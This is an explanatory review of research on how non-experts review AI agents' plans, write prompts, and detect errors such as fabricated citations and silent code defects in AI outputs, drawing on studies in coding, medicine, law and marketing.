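Many coding agents now include a plan mode, in which the agent reads the relevant files, writes a plan and waits for approval before changing anything. A non-expert using this mode judges the steps instead of writing them. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which poor plans led to worse results than no plan at all.

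### Judging a plan they could not have written

Recognising a bad step should be easier than thinking of a good one, and to some extent it is. Ma and colleagues gave their 20 participants a plan to improve without AI. It described an analysis of how employees used Copilot, and the researchers had planted five flaws in it:

| Flaw in the plan | People who caught it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot | 12 |
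| Compares organisations but ignores seniority | 10 |
| Uses only one measure of how much people used it | 9 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a finding | 4 |
| Presents the correlations in an unsuitable chart | 4 |

People can catch the first three by thinking about what the product manager wanted to know. The correlation rule requires some knowledge of statistics. These counts include the experts, so the novices probably did worse than the group as a whole. Participants also reviewed a finished notebook for the same analysis, and nobody caught the two flaws that required comparing the text with the code or the results. One of these flaws was that the written interpretation never mentioned that the correlations were practically zero.

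A plan for the task about departing employees could be harder to judge than this one. Suppose it contained the lines "Create a label from workload and collaboration data" and "Train the model on all available columns." Each sounds reasonable, but together they cause leakage, because the model would be trained on the same data used to create the label. A personnel manager could question the first line, perhaps because people at this company leave over pay and not workload, but would have to know about leakage to object to the second. Domain expertise therefore helps people judge a plan's assumptions about the world, even when they could not have written the technical steps.

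People can misjudge plans for familiar tasks too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for everyday jobs such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and arranging a television repair. Some could edit the assistant's plan before it acted, and others could not. Some plans were faulty. In one type of fault, a step contained two actions, and the assistant could drop one of them because it turned each step into a single action. The researchers found that users could trust a plan too much when it looked plausible. Such findings have led to experiments with prompts that make users question a plan, including *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

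Even professionals often don't read plans closely. Of ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues, five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often expecting to inspect or undo the result later. Practitioners also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its plan would work. One recalled a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's documents.

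In response, the researchers designed Waypoint, which shows the assumptions behind a plan, marks which of them rest on evidence and lets users comment on individual lines. They compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sixteen people with professional software experience reviewed plans for new features in a program they had never seen. With Waypoint, they spent 18.0 minutes on review and revision, versus 8.2 with the ordinary plan modes. They also made more requests for tests or other evidence (20 versus 6) and more requests about what the software should do (15 versus 7).

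They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, and 15 of the 16 felt that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. But a short quiz found no significant difference in understanding, though with only three questions and 16 people, it could have missed a modest improvement.

Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans, and the researchers ran the same tasks another 16 times without a plan. Every version passed the main tests, even one that left out the planned web and mobile changes, so the study can't show that reviewing a plan led to better software. Waypoint did seem to help agents follow reviewers' requests. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requests that the researchers could trace from Waypoint plans into the software, compared with 11 of 18 from ordinary plans. But agents can only follow requests that reviewers think to make, and in seven of the 32 sessions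 these experienced users made none.

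## How well do non-experts write prompts, and how much do they get out of the system?

A language model has only the information the user gives it and what it can find, and people new to a task often don't know what the model needs. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) described an early version of this problem. Its participants, who were not AI experts, prompted by trial and error and drew general conclusions from single cases.

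Feldman and Anderson found in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future* (2024) that a single success can be very misleading. They gave four small Python tasks from introductory courses to each of 67 university students who had never programmed. The tasks appeared as examples of inputs and correct outputs, because people tend to paste a written description into the prompt. Each student described in English what the program should do, and Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote the code. A website then ran the code on the examples and showed which ones failed. Students could try again as often as they liked.

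The non-programmers solved an average of 1.4 of the four tasks. In an earlier experiment with the same tasks, students who had taken one programming course solved 2.6. Feldman and Anderson then submitted every prompt another 20 times, since a language model can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt. The non-programmers' prompts produced correct code in 8.8% of these reruns. Their prompts that had worked during the session worked in only 42% of reruns, compared with 62% for the students who had taken a course. Three non-programmers solved all four tasks, but their prompts succeeded in only 3–15% of reruns, so they had mostly been lucky. The reruns used a different model, StarCoder, which may account for some of the drop.

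The non-programmers failed despite sending more prompts per task than the students who had taken a course (3.5 compared with 2.75). One sent 90 prompts and solved two tasks, and another tried 42 times without success. The website showed them whether the code worked, so they didn't have to check it themselves, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. But they could rarely tell from the code what to change. About a quarter of the students in the earlier experiment looked at the code before the test results, whereas the non-programmers hardly mentioned the code.

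Part of the difference between the groups may come from who signs up for a programming course. The study also provides little evidence about skill in using AI. All 67 students had heard of ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3, but they may not have used either much.

### Missing information matters more than wording

Of the 67 non-programmers, 28 saw their choice of words as a problem, and one suspected there was "a formula or computer language that I needed to know". That is a natural conclusion when two similar prompts give different results. If they were right, the problem would be easy to fix by handing out a list of the right terms.

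In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. They marked the words students used for 12 technical concepts, swapped in other terms that students commonly used, and had two versions of the Llama 3.1 model write code from the edited prompts. Some swaps made the code worse, mostly when the new word meant something else to a programmer. A "set", for example, is a different kind of data from a "list", and code that "prints" a value shows it on the screen without passing it on to the rest of the program. But replacing a student's loose term with the standard one did not reliably improve the code.

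The researchers also examined the information in students' prompts. For each task, experienced teachers listed the facts a prompt should contain, usually three to six, and checked which ones each student had included. Students' last prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every fact, compared with 40% when at least one was missing.

One task was to calculate a grocery bill from a list of quantities and prices and a tax rate. A student told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add the results and add the tax. That calculation is right, but for one example basket it gives 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44. The code passed once the student asked for two decimal places. A human assistant would probably have rounded the bill without being told.

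Students often failed to find the missing fact because they kept rewording the ones they had already given. Some got stuck in a loop, where editing the prompt led back to a failure they had already seen. Attempts that included a loop succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Three quarters of the edits within loops added or removed no facts, and about half of those did not change the level of detail either. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, 13 did so with a new fact, 20 with more detail about a fact already given, and seven with a trivial change.

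The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on content, because Lucchetti and colleagues changed the wording of prompts and measured the effect, but only observed which facts students included. They also drew up the lists of facts partly by looking at successful prompts, so some link with success was likely from the start. A few prompts failed even though they included every fact. In one, the student wrote "if the key is a planet", meaning an actual planet, but the model took "planet" to mean the program's input, which was named "planets". Still, correcting the vocabulary should have fixed more prompts if vocabulary were the main obstacle.

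### What an expert puts into a prompt

Suppose a bakery owner has a spreadsheet with a year of daily sales and wants to know how many sourdough loaves to bake. A novice might write:

> Use these sales figures to work out how many sourdough loaves we should bake each day next month.

Someone used to making forecasts might write:

> Use these sales figures to work out how many sourdough loaves we should bake each day next month. On days when we sold out, assume that customers wanted at least as many loaves as we baked. Leave out 3–16 March, when we were closed for repairs. An unsold loaf costs us £1 and a missed sale loses us £3. Before you start, predict last month from the earlier months and show me how far off you were.

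The second prompt contains no technical terms, but each added sentence changes the answer or helps the owner check it. Without the sentence about selling out, the model may treat 40 loaves as all that customers wanted on a day when 40 had sold out by eleven o'clock. It will then recommend baking about 40 again, and the shop will keep running out.

The costs determine how cautious the bakery should be. One more loaf is worth baking if the chance of selling it, multiplied by £3, is greater than the chance of not selling it, multiplied by £1. That is true whenever the chance of a sale is above 25%, so the bakery should bake enough to meet demand on about three days in four. If it baked only enough for average demand, it would run short on roughly half of all days.

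The owner knew about the repairs, the empty shelves and the costs, but a novice lacks the technical expertise to see that the forecast depends on them. Telling the model to act as a world-class forecaster would change the style of the request without supplying any of these facts.

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (November 2026), Shu, Zhao and colleagues tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, varying only the expertise in the prompt. The agent had to prove mathematical statements to a checking program by answering its questions. In one type of task, the agent claims that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the agent which network it picked. A capable agent can always tell if the structures differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, so over many rounds it will almost certainly guess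 wrong at least once.

The researchers wrote three prompts for each task to represent different types of user, and compared them with a baseline prompt that had no extra guidance:

| Prompt | What it added | Tasks passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical working advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| Student | A general direction for that type of task | 9 |
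| Expert | How the particular problem was put together, and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

The student prompt for the two networks suggested looking for an invariant, a property that stays the same when the labels change. The expert prompt specified which local structure to look for and which odd-or-even calculation to do on it.

The student prompt reduced the number of runs with an inadequate method from 24 to 18, but the number that failed despite a broadly correct method rose from 7 to 13. Having the name of the right approach was not enough for the model to carry it out, even though it could write and run its own code.

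The expert prompt helped Terra about as much as switching to a better model. With the prompt, Terra passed 22 of these tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model from the same family, passed an average of 21 with no extra guidance. Terra's baseline varied little across three runs, so its improvement is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, knowing how they had built each problem, which a real expert would first have to work out. The result therefore shows how much specific knowledge in a prompt can help, and probably overstates what a typical expert would contribute.

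### Professional artists and an image generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared how well professional visual artists and laypeople prompted an image generator. The study included 50 artists, who had worked in art for an average of 22 years, and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education who were equally likely to speak English as a first language. Participants saw a picture and wrote a prompt of up to 30 words. In four trials they tried to copy the picture. In four others, where the opening words of the prompt were fixed, they tried to get an image as different from the picture as possible. The generator made four images from each prompt, and participants chose the best.

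A separate model scored how similar each image was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Artists' copies scored about 0.90, and laypeople's scored 0.03 lower. When the task was to make a different image, laypeople's images scored 0.02 higher than artists'. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in scores for copying and 1% for making a different image.

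Domain expertise gave people a slight advantage, but prior experience with AI had no reliable effect on the scores. Participants rated their own AI experience on a four-point scale, however, which is a crude measure. Artists were no better than laypeople at choosing among the four images, but the images were so alike that the choice made little difference.

The design may have kept the artists' advantage small, because 30 words and two minutes leave little room for a detailed description. But the artists may also have tried harder than the laypeople, which would exaggerate their advantage. The researchers recruited the artists through their own contacts and the laypeople through a website for paid studies, and about a fifth of the artists waived their fee.

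The researchers also had GPT-4o write prompts for the same pictures. It did about as well as the artists at copying them, and on average better than either group at producing something different. A model that is shown exactly what the user wants can describe it at least as well as most people can.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an AI system achieves alone on a task and what people achieve when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a very large gap. The Oxford-led study gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course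 of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

In one study, researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

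The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate was about 26 percentage points lower when the models talked to people than when they worked alone. It was at least another 34 points lower in what people wrote down than in the models' replies. Better prompts could therefore have closed less than half of the total gap.

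Some of the first loss occurred because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

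The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A person can hardly be expected to word a prompt carefully enough to prevent this.

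The advice behind the second loss was mixed, so people were not simply ignoring good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Their shorter lists were not much more accurate, as one would expect of people with no medical training.

The gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller for deciding what to do. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot. The models were from 2024, and participants were reading about symptoms they did not have. People with real symptoms can notice things that a written scenario doesn't mention, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

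The comparison gives the model working alone an important advantage, because it received a complete case description written by doctors, which people at home don't have. Part of the elicitation gap therefore comes from having to notice and describe symptoms, which the participants had to do and the models did not. The gap is a fair measure of how far a test score overstates what the public will get, but a less fair measure of how badly people prompt. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. These did better than real people, so developers who test with them may miss the problems real users have.

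In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) report a more recent gap, in office work. They built simulated companies in which AI agents play the other employees, and asked 54 business and finance professionals to spend workdays there. The tasks are technically easy but require judgement about other people. In one, the worker must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager has agreed. Each task has a list of such checks, and people and AI agents are graded in the same way.

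In the part of the study that covered the most tasks, 33 people with an AI assistant met 58.7% of the checks, while the best model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, met 93.7% working alone. The comparison is uneven because the people's assistant ran on the older Astra 6, which met 85.0% alone. The assistant also could not open spreadsheets or documents, which many of these tasks relied on. The participants were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed.

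A smaller part of the study used eight tasks that needed no spreadsheets, and there the gap was narrower. The 21 participants met 39.6% of the checks without the assistant and 59.6% with it, while Astra 6 alone met 70.0%. Unlike the chatbots in the medical study, this assistant clearly helped, and 19 of the 21 people did better with it. People using the assistant completed 24.4% of their workdays without missing a check, compared with 8.6% for the same model alone. This measure matters most if one mistake can spoil the day. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which models mostly fail through poor judgement, so people's advantage on this measure may not extend to other work.

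Across the whole study, participants overestimated their own scores by an average of 27 points, and their estimates had no relation to their actual scores.

### Which prompting skills do newer models make unnecessary?

A better model can improve the results of a poor prompt, but it can also increase the benefit of writing a better one. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Participants used either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Those using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were probably not padding.

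The researchers then ran the prompts written for the old model on the new one. If Q is the average similarity to the target picture, the total gain splits into two parts:

- Gain from the model = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts) = 0.0084
- Gain from the prompts = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts) = 0.0079

About half of the improvement came from the way people wrote prompts for the better model. Those prompts brought no significant benefit when the researchers ran them on the older model, DALL-E 2, because it could not use the extra detail. The total improvement was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The study compared two groups who each learned one model from scratch, which may be easier than giving up habits formed on an older one.

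People at all levels of performance seemed to benefit from adapting their prompts. In *Study*, MIT Sloan's article about the experiment, co-author David Holtz said that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. This fits the finding that technical vocabulary did little to help the programming students.

Jahani and colleagues also use a simple formula to work out how much effort a user should put into a prompt. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into the prompt. The user's net benefit is this quality minus k for each unit of effort. It is greatest when the effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Jahani and colleagues state that this best effort rises as models improve, but under their formula it rises only while θs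 is less than about 2.7 times k, and falls after that.

For example, suppose a user has a skill of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of effort. As the model's capability rises from 0.2 to 0.27, the best amount of effort rises from 3.5 to 3.7 units. At a capability of 1, it falls to 2.3 units, and quality has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. By this formula, early improvements make detailed prompts worth writing, and later ones make them less necessary. The image experiment may have taken place at an early stage. However, the formula assumes that every bit of effort improves the result, which was plainly not true for the student who sent 90 prompts.

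Finding the exact technical term seems to matter less now. The non-programmers who used Codex were surprised that it did not accept everyday synonyms, but in later tests on Llama 3.1, most substitutions had little effect. Practical working advice may also be becoming less important. In the proof tasks, Terra made errors such as mishandling the checker's protocol in 45.0% of runs with the baseline prompt and 37.5% with the engineer's advice. Sol, a stronger model, made them in only 17.5% of runs without any advice.

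Users may also have to type in less background. Agents in *CoworkerBench* start the day with a role, an inbox and a folder of files, but no detailed prompt, and must work out what needs doing. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, and Astra 6.2, released in November, passed 68.2%. If the relevant facts are in a file the agent can open, and the agent identifies them, users no longer need to know that those facts matter.

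AI models are less able to supply facts that nobody has written down. Some participants in the image experiment used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 tried to improve their prompts by rewriting them without telling the participants. This reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%, because the rewriting often added irrelevant details or changed what the person had meant. GPT-4o wrote good prompts in the study with artists, where it could see the target picture, but the rewriting system had only the user's words and guessed the rest.

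Users therefore still have to supply their purpose and whatever only they know, such as a symptom or that the bread had sold out by eleven. Short courses, such as the 45-minute lesson in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026), try to teach prompting. A model can also help by asking questions, as the chatbots in the medical study occasionally did. A simple way to measure how much this helps would be to run the non-programmers' old prompts on a current model twice, once unchanged and once letting the model ask for missing information.

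## How well do non-experts catch errors in AI outputs?

Even a complete prompt can produce a wrong answer, so the user still has to check the output. How hard an error is to find depends largely on its type. The table lists the types roughly from easiest to hardest to find.

| Type of error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A program stops with an error message | Noticing the message |
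| Wrong statement | A report gives the wrong date for a merger | A reliable source to compare it with |
| Claim not supported by its evidence | A legal memo cites a real case for a ruling the court never made | Reading the source and understanding it |
| Omission | A sales analysis ignores public holidays | Knowing what should have been there |

Ordinary users mostly check AI outputs by comparing them with other sources. Respondents to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google for reputable sites that agreed with the AI, opening the links it supplied, or reading the answer and looking up anything that seemed off. These methods can catch a wrong statement, but the last one only works if something seems off to the user. Many respondents also wanted to know exactly how to check a result.

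People miss some false statements in AI outputs that a quick search would expose. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that cited fabricated sources, and the number has grown every year. Lawyers, judges and people representing themselves all use AI to draft legal documents. The count shows that people miss such errors but not how often, because nobody records the fabricated cases that filers notice and delete.

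Errors are harder to catch when an AI cites a real source that doesn't support its claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claims, so confirming that the case exists would not reveal the problem. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined an AI search system that cites videos and found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 of its claims had no support in the cited video, depending on the subject and how strictly the researchers judged. Most of these claims overstated a conclusion or added a detail, such as an exact percentage, that made the answer sound more authoritative.

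Even specialists who read an AI's sources can miss its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered medical questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, and only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one source supported it. The sources may not have caused all of that difference, since physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support.

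Omissions are at the bottom of the table because they leave nothing on the page to look up. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find a missing authority in an AI-drafted legal document is to redo the research. That seems too strong for specialists, who may notice at once that a famous case is missing, but it is accurate for non-experts.

Doctors don't always find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and did no better on factual errors. Some omissions matter little. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, and doctors who wrote the same notes by hand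 left out the same item 58% of the time. The audit also found one invented procedure, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

### Where checking breaks down

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did between receiving faulty code and accepting it. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, such as calculating members' bills or merging overlapping class times. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

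For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the tests in two, and in the other two passed the tests despite a silent defect. When the code failed, a comment explained what was wrong, and participants readily recognised the fault. The silent defects were much harder, and the researchers distinguish three ways of describing how well people dealt with them:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers asked for ratings of confidence and thoroughness after each task.
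- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether people find the defect and correct it.

The billing task shows how someone can do plenty of the second without achieving the third. The agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but its code also ignored refunds. If the gym charges a member £40 and then refunds it, the balance should be zero, but the faulty code gives £40.

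Participants would not necessarily find the defect by rerunning the example supplied with the task or by asking the agent to check its work. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge gives the right answer, because the code is supposed to ignore cancellations. To find the defect, participants had to test a refund or spot the fault in the code.

The participants did the tasks in two rounds, each with one silent defect. The researchers followed 71 silent-defect cases through the stages of checking.

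| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

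Participants missed or failed to fix the other 43. In two thirds of these cases, they tested nothing specific to what the code was meant to do. They ran only the required tests in six cases and did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, in 23. In another five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but they did not see what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

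The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate for AI-written code. Nine of the 12 people who had the faulty billing code fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed the code for class times, which wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Knowing what a refund should do to a bill probably helped people fix the billing code, whereas fixing the class-times code required them to think of a boundary case.

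### Skill, confidence and feedback

More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience delegating long tasks to AI agents had no detectable link with success at finding the AI's errors, which suggests that skill in using AI can't replace technical expertise here.

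Participants' confidence was little help in telling which code was faulty. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. People who gave high ratings throughout were not necessarily more careful than people who gave low ones.

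Successful participants also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 in the failed cases. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code after finding the problem. They also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably predicted whether someone was about to miss a defect.

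After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. In the second round, they fixed 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests, since nearly everyone already did so. But they recognised the defect in 54.3% of cases, up from 30.6%, and more of their checks seemed to address the actual requirements. One participant, who had been sure that all three solutions were right, began looking for traps after learning that one had failed.

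That is a large gain after a small amount of feedback, but every participant received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Participants also found out that one in three tasks contained a hidden fault, which is unusual feedback because people seldom learn in ordinary work which of the outputs they accepted were wrong. The feedback barely changed participants' average confidence on these tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

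A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is more a lead for further research than a finding.

### Marketing professionals who knew there were mistakes

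Everyone in that experiment knew some Python and could look at the code, but many people who ask an AI system to analyse data see only an explanation of what it did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such people can use their knowledge of the subject to find flaws. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly and had no professional experience in programming or data science.

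Participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. A Llama 3.1 model had written and run the code, then explained its methods and results in plain English. The researchers made sure each explanation matched the code. To discourage participants from simply trusting the AI, they warned them in a highlighted note with every task that it often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing any shortcomings. They received $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

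Participants still missed flaws that could have led to bad decisions. Many flaws were each spotted by just one person, no flaw was found consistently, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and half of the participants didn't object, although noticing this takes no technical knowledge. Most also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing would know about.

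Another analysis compared two ways of predicting sales and chose the one with the lower mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. That error was about 134 million. Its square root, about 11,600, gives a rough idea of the size of a typical error, but a reader would need to know normal weekly sales to judge whether that is good. One model had a lower error than the other, but both could still be useless. A chief marketing officer saw part of the problem, complaining that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies and thought comparing two models was a productive idea.

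Participants could spot some technical flaws. Of the 79 flaws they reported, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% required neither kind of expertise, with some flaws counted more than once. Most of the flaws available to find were partly technical, so these shares don't show that people were better at spotting technical flaws than other flaws. Participants noticed mistakes in what the AI had done more often than steps it had left out. Some of their objections were also wrong; for example, one manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing a model than for training it.

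The list of flaws is also debatable. When Virk and Liu asked the AI to find the best settings for advertising and other factors, it stayed within the range of past values. Nobody noticed this, and they count it as a flaw because a company can spend more than it has before. But a data scientist might defend the restriction, since the data can't show what happens outside that range.

### Clearer steps and alternative methods

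The researchers then tested two explanations for the missed flaws. People might overlook the AI's decisions when they appear in the middle of a paragraph, or they might not be able to imagine what else it could have done. In a second survey, 18 new participants each judged four analyses set out as separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives to each decision.

On the pricing task, eight of nine people spotted the flaw when they saw separate steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When alternatives were added, four of nine spotted it. The alternatives were often technical, such as other ways to measure a model's error, and may have distracted people from a simple problem. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives did not point to those flaws. Perhaps seeing other options made people think harder.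 These differences are only suggestive, because nine people saw each version and the second survey used new AI responses.

Only some participants could tell when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained who could. The study shows that a warning, a cash incentive and some knowledge of the business are not enough to make checking reliable. It included no data scientists, so it can't show how many of the flaws a specialist would have caught.

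### What novice students write down when they check

People who look for planted errors know they are being tested. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied how students checked AI outputs in ordinary coursework. They used journals that 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept over ten weeks. For every exchange with an AI system, students recorded the prompt and the response, judged whether the response was correct, and rated their confidence in their judgement. If they found a flaw, they also had to describe what they did about it.

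The students rated 790 of the 962 responses in their journals (82.2%) as perfect. They reported minor flaws in 167 and major hallucinations, meaning serious invented content, in five. Of the 172 responses where they reported stepping in, 74.4% had what the researchers call a fitness problem. These responses were, for example, too generic, too complicated or unsuited to the project, but not necessarily wrong. Only 29 responses (16.9% of the 172, or 3% of all responses) had a correctness problem, such as a factual or logical error.

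Students can judge whether a response suits their task partly from what they already know. One student designing a medical-device workflow saw that a response lacked details specific to the device and added them. Finding a logical error usually takes more knowledge of the method. Students diagnosed a particular error in 12 of the 172 cases and used outside evidence in eight. More often, they edited the response or changed the prompt.

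The journals can't show how many errors the students missed, because nobody independently checked the responses. Some of the 790 may well have been perfect. Students also had a reason to call a response perfect, since reporting a flaw on the form meant more writing. The course was mostly about requirements and design, where questions of fitness come up more often than in programming.

Students were less confident in their judgement when they reported a minor flaw than when they rated a response as perfect. The difference was 0.43 points on a five-point scale among the 25 students who gave both ratings, who were only a small part of the class. This suggests that noticing one problem makes people wonder what else they have missed. Students who notice no problems don't have that reason to doubt their judgement, even if the response contains a serious error.

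### The same errors shown to specialists and beginners

Medical experiments can test expertise more directly, because researchers can give the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 20 radiology residents (doctors training to interpret medical scans). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

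The residents read 15 fictional cases, each with a written description of the scans and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The residents then chose the next step, such as ordering a biopsy or returning the patient to annual screening.

Early-stage residents chose correctly 77.3% of the time when given a reasonable estimate, but only 45.3% when the estimate was wrong. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the cases that described cancer, a falsely low estimate reduced the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

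Some residents assessed the case correctly and still followed the AI. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident had put the case in the right risk category, 19.4% of responses still gave the treatment plan that matched the AI's mistake. Similarly, some programmers in the coding experiment found a defect but didn't fix it.

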